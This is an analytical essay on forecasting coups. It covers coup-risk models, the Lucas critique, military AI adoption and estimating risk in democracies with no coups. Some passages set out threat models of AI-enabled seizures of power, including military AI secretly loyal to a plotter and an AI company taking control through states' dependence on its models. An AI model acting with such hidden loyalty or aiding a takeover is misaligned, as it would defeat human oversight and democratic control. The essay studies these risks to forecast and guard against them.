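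The models ranked some of these countries near the top. By April 2020, four months before the first Malian coup, CoupCast placed Mali among the countries most likely to have one that year, according to The Conversation's *Mali celebrates after president's ouster but there are few good coups* (2020). *Predicting Regime Change* credits CoupCast with predicting upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. Chad was also one of five countries that Ward and Beger singled out for 2017, four years before the upheaval there.

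There is less evidence for the other countries, partly because CoupCast's public monthly estimates ended in August 2021, before six of the nine African coups. Much of the remaining evidence was produced after the coups. The LSE students' model gave Burkina Faso a high risk for 2022, and nine of the ten past cases most similar to Burkina Faso's were followed by coups, but the students built and tested the model on data running to 2024. *Predicting coups in real time* (2025) argues that a random forest could have warned of Guinea's coup months ahead. *Anatomy of a coup* (2022), by Maplecroft, a company that sells risk ratings, says that virtually every country with a successful coup in the previous five years had been in the top 40 of its instability index. But the top 40 includes about a fifth of the world's countries, and a country may have entered it because of its coup.

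Even so, few of these countries should have surprised a modeller. Soldiers had tried to seize power in Gabon in January 2019, and Sudan's army had removed Omar al-Bashir that April. According to Inkstick's *When Putsch Comes to Shove*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that recent successful coups and low economic development were among the structural factors that made the countries that had coups in 2021 and early 2022 vulnerable. Most models already use these predictors. Gabon fits least well because it produces oil and has a much higher income than the Sahel countries.

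The number of coups was a surprise. IRI's letter, written after Mali's coup in August 2020, used CoupCast's figures to argue that a comeback was "highly improbable". CoupCast put the chance of a coup somewhere in the world at 83% in 2020, down from 93% in 2019, and the chance of one in Africa at 57%, down from 71%. Under a Poisson model, a 57% chance of at least one coup implies an average of −ln(1 − 0.57), or about 0.84, coups in Africa that year. This was a reasonable forecast for 2020, but IRI was wrong to assume that the low level would last.

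ACCORD's chronology lists six coup attempts in Africa in 2021, one each in Niger, Chad, Mali and Guinea and two in Sudan. Four of the six succeeded. If the average had still been 0.84 a year, the probability of six or more attempts would have been about 1 in 4,000. With double that average, it would still have been just under 1%. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence that the average had changed, because 2021 stands out as the worst year in a long time, and the worst year in any two decades will look unlikely. CoupCast would also have raised its forecasts after the coup in Mali, since a recent coup is one of its strongest predictors.

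Ward and Beger's forecast total of about five coup attempts worldwide had looked too high for 2017, but there were seven in 2021. Recalibrating to recent data helps only if the recent rate lasts, and a forecaster who had lowered every probability to match the quiet years would have done worse in 2021 than one who had kept the original, higher ones.

It is harder to say why coups came back. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) doubts that plotters learned tactics from one another and suggests that the international reaction may matter more. That fits Goemans and Marinov's model in reverse. A junta with another source of money and arms has less to fear from losing Western aid, so β goes back up. Goemans and Marinov ended their main analysis in 2001 partly to exclude China's growing presence in poor countries, and IRI's letter mentioned that Russian, Chinese and Iranian support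 for proxy regimes could bring more coups. Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, has dissolved the political parties and extended military rule until at least 2030. In Chad and Gabon the coup leaders held elections and won, whereas in about three quarters of the earlier cases that Goemans and Marinov studied, the coup leader was out of power after the election.

Coups have continued since then. In October 2025 an army unit in Madagascar sided with protesters and its colonel took over as president. In November officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power the day before presidential election results were due. In December soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal forces defeated them with Nigerian help. Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau have had many coups, whereas Benin had not had a successful one since 1972. These three attempts are in line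 with the two to four a year that were normal between 2001 and 2016, so the coups of 2021 may have been a burst rather than a lasting return to higher rates.

The attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 came from inside a military regime. Junior officers and frontline soldiers fought troops loyal to Tchiani in the capital for several hours, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Many of the mutineers had served in the south-west, where jihadists have inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. In 2025 soldiers at another garrison had mutinied over poor living conditions and short supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that Russian forces intervened during the August mutiny.

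### The need for soldiers did not change

If Goemans and Marinov are right, both shifts mainly changed how attractive it was to hold power after a coup. Neither removed the cooperation requirement, which is the number or share of people who must help, or at least not resist, for a seizure of power to succeed. In Niger, the regime was in danger because its soldiers were tired of suffering in a war they had little say in, and it survived because other soldiers fought for it. An army of machines would not have had that grievance, and it could not have chosen whether to turn on the regime or defend it.

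In the model, donors mostly affected β, the chance of keeping power without elections. AI that replaced soldiers and officials could raise both β and α, the chance of seizing power. The plotter deterred by donor pressure had an α of 0.5, a β of 0.4 and a q of 0.3. If AI raised α to 0.9, the coup would be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 even with elections to follow, and the plotter would go ahead. If AI also raised β to 0.9, the coup would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without elections, and the plotter would have no reason to call them.

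If a coup model ranked countries well through both shifts, we have some reason to trust it through the next change in foreign aid or great-power rivalry. But it would probably have ranked them well whether or not its rankings depend on plotters needing thousands of people to cooperate. Its success should therefore barely change our estimate of how well it would work if plotters no longer needed that cooperation.

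## Judging whether AI would break the link between past predictors and future coups

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and the main forecasting models included it. Governments could use those models to estimate how many jobs they would gain by accepting more inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the pattern would change once a government tried to exploit it.

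### Lucas's argument

Lucas imagined producers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell why. If demand for that product has gone up, they should hire workers and make more of it. If all prices are going up together, they should change nothing. Since they can't tell, they respond partway:

output above trend = θ × β × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how strongly producers respond to what they believe is a better price. θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they put down to their own market. It equals τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is how much prices vary between markets and σ² is how much the general price level varies around what people expected.

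Suppose β is 1, τ² and σ² are equal, so θ is 0.5, and everyone expects 2% inflation. If inflation turns out to be 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist with data from many such years would conclude that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a point, and that permanent 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend. But once inflation is 6% every year, people expect it, and output returns to trend. If inflation also becomes more erratic, so that σ² is three times τ², θ falls to 0.25 and surprise inflation has only half its old effect.

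The economist estimated the relationship correctly for the years in the data, but it stopped holding when producers, who had adapted to the old policy, adapted to the new one. Lucas thought forecasting models in general had this problem, because their equations describe people's decisions, which depend on circumstances that a new policy changes. He was less worried about short-term forecasts, because forecasters keep correcting their equations for recent errors and people often take time to adapt.

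Lucas wrote about government policy, and mentioned only in a footnote that new technology can shift these relationships too. But his reasoning carries over to plotters, who also decide in the light of their circumstances. Applied to AI and coups, it has three steps:

1. Predictors such as income and past coups work because they stand in for plotters' motives, their opportunities and the difficulty of recruiting helpers.
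2. AI could remove much of the need for helpers.
3. The weights that modellers estimated from past coups would then no longer describe the risk.

### How much of the protection comes from needing helpers

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explains why recruiting matters by summarising the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince each unit that the others have already joined, which is why they seize radio stations. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can prevail if the rest don't know that most of their colleagues still support the government.

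On this theory, some standard predictors partly measure what soldiers expect of one another. Officers in a country with a recent coup have seen their colleagues go along with one, while officers in an old democracy expect their colleagues to refuse, so they refuse too. If machines replaced those officers, these expectations would not matter much.

Income is harder to interpret. Soldiers in a poor country may be easier to recruit, but poverty also gives people grievances, and control of the state may be one of the few ways to get rich. A prime minister in a rich democracy who can expect a pension and a well-paid second career has less reason to seize power. These differences in motive would remain even if plotters no longer needed soldiers, which is the best reason to think that existing models would keep some of their value.

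The coup record does not show how much of rich old democracies' protection from coups comes from weak motives and how much from the difficulty of recruiting, because these countries have both. The size of each share greatly affects how much AI could raise the risk. Suppose a poor country with a recent coup has a 4% chance of an attempt each year and a rich old democracy has a 0.02% chance. In a logistic regression, the gap between their values of z, the log-odds of an attempt, is about 5.3. If AI removes the difficulty of recruiting, the rich democracy's annual risk rises to 0.06% if that difficulty accounts for a fifth of the gap, 0.3% if it accounts for half, and 1.4% if it accounts for four fifths.

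Executive takeovers provide a little evidence about the split, since a sitting leader has less recruiting to do than a colonel. Davidson says that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but much less so against executive ones, and gives Hungary and Venezuela as examples. That suggests that the difficulty of recruiting provides much of the protection. But elected leaders also have different motives from officers (some face prosecution if they lose office, for instance), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recruiting.

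### How soon plotters could do without soldiers

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, doubts that armed forces will hand over control to AI any time soon. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) points out that the US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that most of its equipment is operated by people, under guard and offline. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid.

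He also argues that armies replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

His essay draws on *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a longer study he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In it he describes eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. The army took twelve years to change its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. In Ukraine, where the pressure to automate is about as strong as it could be, every unmanned system still needs at least one pilot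 and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects competition to overcome such barriers eventually (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026). Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If one country's forces rely on AI, its rivals will need AI to defend themselves, until every military depends on it completely. Cotra thinks they might all depend on one company, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could soon have systems that only its own AI can defend against. The loyalty of the army and the police would then depend on how that company had trained its models.

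*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that such dependence would be hard to undo, because a country that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators. Steckler's examples are evidence against inevitability, since armies have often kept inferior equipment for decades after better equipment was available.

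Steckler and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Cotra gives no dates, and her most extreme scenario depends on a very rapid acceleration of AI research. Steckler accepts that a total war with a country like China would reduce most of the barriers, though building factories and solving some technical problems would still take time. Without such a war, machines seem unlikely to replace most American soldiers within the next few years. A forecaster could therefore estimate the chance of a major war first, and then the pace of automation with and without one.

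Steckler's October essay is also about rogue AI that attacks the military from outside. A president or general who plans a coup already commands the crews and can get into the armouries without hacking anything. They also don't need to control 750 bases, since past plotters have often succeeded with a few battalions in the capital. For a coup, the most important factor is how far the government has automated the forces near its own buildings.

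But crewed and offline equipment would help the defenders. A general with a battalion of loyal robots would still have to worry about crews who rejected the new government and flew helicopters that nobody could switch off remotely. Steckler's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that plotters could soon do without soldiers altogether, but weaker against the idea that they could manage with fewer. According to figures he cites, AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a pilot who used to need about seven drones to reach one target now needs fewer than two, so a plotter would still need pilots, but far fewer of them.

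### Office work is changing faster

The military has adopted AI much faster in planning and administration. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) describes an internal Pentagon platform for generative AI that debuted 54 days after the order to launch it. About six months later, it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, who had created 100,000 custom agents. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

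Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will use AI agents for logistics, maintenance and offensive hacking within a few years. But adoption may be uneven. A War on the Rocks article warns that it will stay confined to a few offices without more staff, more infrastructure and clearer policy. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) expects US forces to fight most of their future operations with poor connectivity or none, which would limit any system that relies on a distant data centre. The number of users is also a poor measure of dependence, because an officer who drafts memos with a chatbot can still refuse to draft an illegal one.

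Even so, plotters could probably replace planners and clerks with AI before they could replace soldiers. That would help them keep a plot secret, because fewer people would know about it. It could also help them govern after a takeover. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which soldiers gave up power because so much of society had stopped cooperating that they could not run the country. AI administrators might have let them stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares a government that relies on AI for administration, security and justice to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its taxpayers.

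Machines might not have to do most of the work in a coup. Davidson suggests that if 10% of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to seize power. This assumes that the remaining human forces also do nothing, which is less likely while they still operate most of the equipment.

### Three ways a forecast could go wrong

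AI could change the risk of coups in three ways, and each calls for a different correction. It could make coups more likely everywhere, change how much each predictor matters, or create a route to power that the coup data do not cover. The table shows an invented example of each. The baseline is three coup attempts a year worldwide, and there are 25 rich old democracies.

| | Poor country with a recent coup | Rich old democracy | Attempts worldwide per year |
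|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4% | 0.02% | 3.0 |
| Higher level everywhere | 7.7% | 0.04% | about 6 |
| Wealth and democracy protect half as much | 4% | 0.3% | 3.07 |
| New route in rich democracies | 4% | 0.12% | 3.03 |

Cheap AI that helps any plotter with planning and propaganda could raise the risk of coup attempts everywhere. This would change only the constant b₀, so countries' risk rankings would hold and a single adjustment would correct every forecast. Forecasters would notice the change fairly soon, because over three years they would expect 9 attempts and see about 18. If attempts were independent, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 200 times.

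Changed weights are a bigger problem for anyone interested in rich democracies. In the example, the risk in these countries rises about fourteenfold, but the world total barely changes. With 25 such countries, the expected wait for the first attempt falls from 200 years to 14. A forecaster who checked the model every year against the number of coups would see nothing wrong for a decade or more. A modeller can correct for this only by estimating new weights, but there would be almost no cases to estimate them from.

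The weights might also change in only some countries. Rich countries will probably automate their armies before poor ones, so a model could still work well in the Sahel, where most of the recent data come from, after it stops working in Europe.

A seizure of power led by an AI company would be a new route. Re-estimating the model would not help, because most coup lists would leave the event out even if it happened. The forecaster has to estimate the risk of a company-led seizure separately and combine it with the risk of an ordinary coup. If the ordinary risk is 0.02% a year and the company-led risk is 0.1%, the total is 1 − 0.9998 × 0.999, or about 0.12%. This assumes that the new route doesn't replace the old one. If some officers who would have attempted an ordinary coup joined forces with a company instead, the ordinary risk would fall, and so would the total.

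Lucas's example contained two of these changes. Higher average inflation moved the constant in the economist's equation, and more erratic inflation changed the slope.

### How often economists have found such breaks

Lucas expected the errors to be large. The standard method assumed that firms would treat a tax credit as permanent. He calculated that a credit they knew to be temporary could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as one they thought was permanent. Later economists had trouble finding effects like this in real data. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for his argument. Many of the studies that tested the argument rejected it.

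One possible explanation is that the tests were too weak. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which Lucas was right and applied the usual test to it. The test failed to detect the problem in samples of realistic size. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) found another flaw. The standard tests assume that random shocks are equally large before and after a policy change, but the US economy became calmer after the Federal Reserve got tougher on inflation in the early 1980s. Once Lubik and Surico corrected for this, they found the kind of shift that Lucas had predicted.

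Another explanation is that the policy changes were too small. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy, and changed the policy by about as much as the Federal Reserve actually had. A simple model that ignored expectations still looked stable. Rudebusch writes that this can happen if the policy changes little or if people's behaviour does not depend on it very strongly. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, likewise argue that old estimates remain usable if a change is too small to alter people's beliefs about the kind of policy they live under. Economists still rely on this reasoning, for example in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026).

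The Phillips curve has since become much flatter. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) discusses the economists McLeay and Tenreyro's view that the measured slope changed because central banks changed how they set policy. If they are right, the Phillips curve shows the effect that many tests had missed.

For coups, this record supports assuming by default that existing predictor weights will still hold after modest changes, such as a chatbot that helps a colonel write a proclamation. That assumption does not cover a battalion that cannot refuse orders, which would be a far more drastic change than the policy shifts in these studies.

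The record also shows that failing to find a break means little when data are scarce. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated 120 observations from an economy in which almost every coefficient changed sign halfway through. Standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time, although shifts in the average were easy to detect. Hendry concludes that sudden forecast failures in economics come mostly from shifts in averages and have little to do with the Lucas critique. Coup forecasters have more reason to worry about changes in coefficients, because these are the hardest to detect and would matter most in rich democracies.

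Lucas's followers responded to his argument by building models from people's goals and constraints, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. These models have been less stable than they hoped. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, found that some of them were less stable than simpler models that extrapolated from the past. Hurtado, of the Bank of Spain, found that the estimates of a standard modern model would also have shifted markedly in the 1970s if it had been re-estimated as new data came in. So a forecaster who replaces a coup regression with a model of how plotters recruit helpers should also test whether that model stays stable.

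### Governments and plotters will also react

Governments respond to warnings, which makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of a coup in each of 100 cases, and the governments halve that risk by raising soldiers' pay and reassigning suspect commanders. About five coups will follow instead of ten. The model will look badly calibrated even though its forecasts would have been right if the governments had done nothing.

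The same could happen with AI. Cotra proposes a rule that an AI company's models must put the law above the company's orders, with outside inspectors to check that they do. She would also require companies to sell any model they use internally. If the first rule worked, a model would refuse an illegal order much as an officer in an old democracy does now, and a democracy's age might still predict its safety.

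Rulers can also use AI to watch their own officers, which would make ordinary coups harder. The total number of coups could then fall while executive takeovers became easier, and a forecaster who looked only at coup counts would miss the second change. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in some democracies, including the United States and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big part of the reason. But they also describe how digital tools helped Hungarians vote out a powerful incumbent and helped protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh force their leaders from office. It is not obvious whether rulers or their opponents will gain more.

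The first plotters to rely on AI will not know how well it works. If they overrate it, several attempts may fail before one succeeds. If they underrate it, plotters may hold off until someone succeeds, and others may then follow quickly. Lucas made a related point about economic policy, arguing that outsiders can predict how people will respond only if both groups have the same understanding of what those people are facing. They usually don't share an understanding of a new technology, so a period without coup attempts after AI becomes capable enough to enable one would be only weak evidence of safety.

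### Signs that a break is under way

The clearest sign in the coup record that AI had broken the link would be a seizure of power that succeeded even though most of the soldiers and officials it would once have needed refused to help. Successful attempts by unusually small groups would also be evidence, as would attempts in countries that the models rank as safe. A general increase in coups would be weak evidence, since the number jumped in 2021 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

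Waiting for coup data to show a statistical change would take too long. Suppose 10% of coup attempts now happen in the countries that models rank as safest, and AI doubles this share to 20%. A forecaster would need about 70 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard test. At three or four attempts a year, collecting that many would take around 20 years.

Earlier signs would come from the armed forces. The most useful measure is probably how many people it takes to operate each armed machine, especially in units that guard the capital or can reach it within hours. Most drones currently need one or more. If one operator could command fifty armed vehicles, and machines also launched, refuelled and rearmed them, a coup would need the cooperation of far fewer people, even if the rest of the military had hardly changed.

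Forecasters should also watch who is allowed to give these machines orders, and whether the machines can refuse. A Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler notes that this wording is deliberately loose. The directive was due for an update by September 2026, and a version that let the president command armed systems without officers in between would be a serious warning. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Further cuts to independent testing would also be a serious warning, because it is one of the few ways to find a hidden loyalty.

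An army could fairly easily test its dependence on a single company by switching off that company's models during an exercise and seeing which units can still operate. If most of them can, Cotra's scenario is still some way off. It would also be reassuring if military AI reliably refused unlawful orders from its own commanders in trials, or if armies in a major war bought large numbers of autonomous weapons and still kept crews in charge of them.

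## Estimating the risk in democracies that have had no coups

Until signs like these appear, a forecaster needs a starting figure for countries such as Canada and Sweden. Dividing their coups by their country-years gives zero, which can't be the right forecast because it would mean a coup there is impossible. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate risk from a record with no events.

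### Turning zero coups into a probability

If 25 rich, old democracies each went 60 years without a coup, they would have 1,500 coup-free country-years between them. If every country-year carried the same risk p, and the years were independent, the chance of no coups in n country-years would be (1 − p)ⁿ.

One approach is to ask how high p could be before such a quiet record became surprising. By convention, that means a chance of less than 5%, so the limit is the value of p that solves

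(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,500 country-years it gives an upper limit of 0.2% a year.

A central estimate also requires some belief about p from before the forecaster saw the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every value of p between 0 and 1 the same initial weight. After n quiet years, each value's weight is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

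∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it gives 1/1,502, or about 0.07% a year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred initial weights proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which are largest near 0 and 1. The average then becomes 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.03% a year.

Both formulas amount to adding imaginary observations to the record. Laplace's adds one coup and one quiet year, and Jeffreys's adds half of each. Since there are no real coups, the numerator contains only the imaginary ones, so Laplace's estimate is twice Jeffreys's. Imaginary quiet years matter much less because the record already has so many real ones. Adding half a coup and 24.5 quiet years, to start from the worldwide rate of 2% for successful coups, would still give an estimate of 0.03%.

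Over the next ten years, the same 25 countries would add 250 country-years. The chance of at least one coup among them would be about 8% on Jeffreys's estimate, 15% on Laplace's and 39% at the upper limit. Two forecasters using the same historical data could therefore differ by nearly a factor of two because one used Jeffreys's estimate and the other used Laplace's.

### When trouble comes in clusters

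These calculations treat Denmark in 1975 and Denmark in 1976 as separate tests, although the country had much the same politicians, officers and economy in both years. Neighbouring countries also share crises. Democracy collapsed in Germany and Austria in 1933, in Estonia and Latvia in 1934 and in Greece in 1936.

If coups in rich democracies also came in clusters of five, the 1,500 country-years without a coup would amount to only 300 independent observations, because the five country-years in each block would either all have coups or all have none. The upper limit would rise to 1% a year, Laplace's estimate to 0.33% and Jeffreys's to 0.17%.

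The forecaster must then group future country-years into blocks too. The next 250 country-years contain only 50 blocks, so the upper limit on the chance of at least one coup is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, which is still 39%. Someone who raised the annual limit to 1% but still treated the 250 years as independent would get 92%. Clustering makes the risk to any one country more uncertain and means that other coups might accompany the first, but it doesn't make a first coup somewhere on the list more likely.

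### The dispute over the United States

Political scientists' risk estimates for the United States mostly cover democratic breakdown, which includes executive takeovers as well as coups. In the publication Good Authority, Daniel Treisman estimated that the annual risk of breakdown in the United States in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000. He estimated that the risk had been 78 times as high in Weimar Germany in 1932 and 203 times as high in Chile in 1972.

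Multiplying 1 in 3,000 by 78 gives a risk of only 2.6%, and multiplying it by 203 gives less than 7%. The ratios sound reassuring because readers know that democracy then failed in Germany and Chile, but a forecaster using Treisman's model in 1932 would have said that German democracy was very likely to survive the following year. This doesn't refute the model, since unlikely things happen, but it shows that a democracy can fail while its estimated risk is still low.

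Adam Przeworski, of New York University, gave a far smaller number. In a September 2020 Washington Post interview, reprinted in Concilium Civitas' *Profesor Adam Przeworski w "Washington Post" o prezydencie Trumpie* (2020), he put the chance that one side in an American election would refuse to respect the result at 1 in 1.8 million. That was per election, so the yearly risk would be about a quarter of that. Przeworski (2020), in *The American Exceptionalism*, gave 1 in 1.6 million elections, and Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, gave about 1 in a billion. Przeworski (2025), in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary*, again gave 1 in 1.8 million, but per country-year instead of per election.

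The blogger Skeptonomics objected that no one could measure such a small probability with data on so few democracies. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* counts 1,076 country-years in democracies more than 50 years old, none of which became a dictatorship. The upper limit on the risk is 0.34% a year, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no collapses in that many years. The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit because it uses a 5% chance instead. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 0.1% a year if all those years were independent, and 3.7% if each of the 25 countries counts as a single observation. The blogger considers both extremes implausible and settles on 0.2% to 1%, which corresponds to an effective sample of 100 to 500 independent observations.

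Skeptonomics is right about the 1 in 1.8 million figure. The rule of three would give an upper limit that low only after 5.4 million elections without a breakdown. The blogger's own range is much less certain. It rests on a guess about how independent the years were, as the blogger more or less admits, and Jeffreys's formula would halve it. The range also leaves out the evidence from younger democracies about how risk falls with age.

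Treisman's estimate of 1 in 3,000 is easier to defend. It happens to equal the Jeffreys estimate for 1,500 country-years without a coup, so a simple count over a realistic number of country-years could support a similar figure.

### What each estimate extrapolates from

*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021) describes a later version of Treisman's model, a survival model that estimates the chance that a democracy breaks down in a given year if it has lasted until then. Each predictor multiplies a baseline risk. When Treisman used Polity, an index that runs from −10 to +10 and classes scores of 6 or more as democratic, doubling a country's income cut its risk by about a third. Each extra percentage point of economic growth cut it by 8%, and each past breakdown roughly quadrupled it.

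Leaving aside foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. In 2018 the United States had an income of $55,000 per person, and Polity had rated it a democracy for 218 years. His estimate therefore assumes that extra income keeps reducing the risk at the same rate above the level where failures stop. The assumption about income is modest, because going from $26,000 to $55,000 lowers the estimated risk by less than 40%.

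Treisman also calculates that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in one year to raise the country's risk to Chile's in 1972. This is a bigger extrapolation. No rich democracy has had a contraction close to that size in peacetime, so nobody knows whether an 8% change per point would still apply.

Treisman tested simpler versions of the model that used only income and the state's administrative capacity. Using data up to 1999, they predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 on Polity's definition, and 22 occurred. On the V-Dem index, they predicted 19, but 40 occurred. These are useful tests of the predicted world total but weak tests of the risk in rich, old democracies, because about two thirds to three quarters of all past breakdowns were in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000.

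Przeworski instead looked at how often power had passed peacefully from one party to another. He divided each country's history into electoral spells, unbroken runs of elections held according to the rules, and counted the handovers in each. Of 423 spells, 214 broke down before the first handover. Of the 23 that reached six handovers, one broke down at that point, and none of the 18 that went further did. He argues that losers accept defeat because they expect to win again, and that accepting defeat becomes a habit with repetition. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) reports that 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had such a handover by 2008.

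The pattern is convincing, but 18 spells without a breakdown put an upper limit of about 15% on the chance that such a spell ever ends in breakdown. The risk per election is much lower because each spell contains many elections, but the further drop to one in a million comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve that Przeworski fitted.

His 2021 article uses a probit regression, which turns a country's score into a probability using the tail of the bell curve. A score of −3 means a risk of about 1 in 740, and a score of −6 about 1 in a billion. Logistic regression, which most coup models use, has a thicker tail. Suppose both curves give one country a risk of 1 in 100, and a second country's score is twice as far below zero. The logistic curve gives the second country a risk of about 1 in 9,800, and the probit curve about 1 in 600,000. Both curves would fit past breakdowns about equally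 well, because nearly all breakdowns occurred in countries with much higher risks.

The United States had 22 handovers before 2020, more than almost any other country. Przeworski notes that excluding it doesn't change his results, so the United States did not create the pattern. But this can't show whether the pattern continues at such high numbers of handovers.

### Thresholds that move

Rich democracies have no recorded failures partly because researchers choose the income threshold after seeing where the failures are. In 1997 Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed that no democracy had ever failed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. By 2021 Przeworski counted 40 democracies above that threshold, with a combined total of about 1,300 years. One of them, Thailand, had collapsed when its army took power in 2014.

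A single coup changes the estimates considerably. For k events in n years, Laplace's formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2) and Jeffreys's becomes (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). The numerator in the rule of three rises from 3 to 4.7 after one event and to 6.3 after two. Counting Thailand's coup doubles Laplace's estimate for those 1,300 years from 0.08% to 0.15% and triples Jeffreys's from 0.04% to 0.12%. The upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.23% to 0.36%.

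Treisman's income threshold has also changed. He wrote on the website Good Authority that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000. The 2021 draft put the threshold at $26,000 because two indices had stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in 2018.

The highest income at which a democracy has broken down will probably rise again. Treisman's list has about 80 breakdowns on Polity's definition that did not result from an invasion, and the recent rate is about 12 a decade. If the next 12 came from the same mix of countries as the last 80, the chance that at least one would set a new income record would be 12/92, or about 13%. The actual chance is probably higher, because democracies have become richer. A breakdown at $28,000 would be little evidence about the United States, but anyone who had set their cut-off at $26,000 could no longer count zero breakdowns above it.

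### How many of the zeros depend on definitions

France is the hardest case to classify. In May 1958 settlers and army officers seized the government building in Algiers and demanded that Charles de Gaulle return to power. Paratroopers took Corsica and prepared to land near Paris. On 1 June, before they landed, the National Assembly voted de Gaulle in as prime minister, and then let him write a new constitution. The army got the leader it wanted through a lawful vote held under the threat of force. Polity records a breakdown of democracy that year, but Treisman leaves it out of his breakdown percentages because it was not a coup, a civil war, an invasion or an incumbent's power grab.

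In April 1961, four retired generals led part of the same army in a revolt against de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. They held Algiers for four days, until it became clear that most conscripts would not follow them. This revolt fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt much better, since serving officers and their regiments joined it.

Whether the April 1961 coup attempt in France counts against old democracies depends on when French democracy began. If we count from the end of the German occupation, French democracy was about 16 years old, and a 50-year cut-off excludes France. If we count from before the occupation, it was more than 80 years old, and the coup attempt was the first in an old democracy. The age of American democracy also depends on the index used, ranging from 50 to 219 years in 2018.

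Greece and Spain are easier to exclude. Greek colonels seized power in April 1967, a few weeks before an election, and their regime lasted until 1974. But Treisman's list dates the end of Greek democracy to 1949 under the Polity index and to 1965 under another index, LIED, so the colonels' coup doesn't count as the breakdown of a democracy under either. Spain had held its first free election since the civil war less than four years before a coup attempt in February 1981. A lieutenant colonel and about 200 armed police held the parliament hostage overnight, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos opposed the coup on television, and the plotters gave up the next day.

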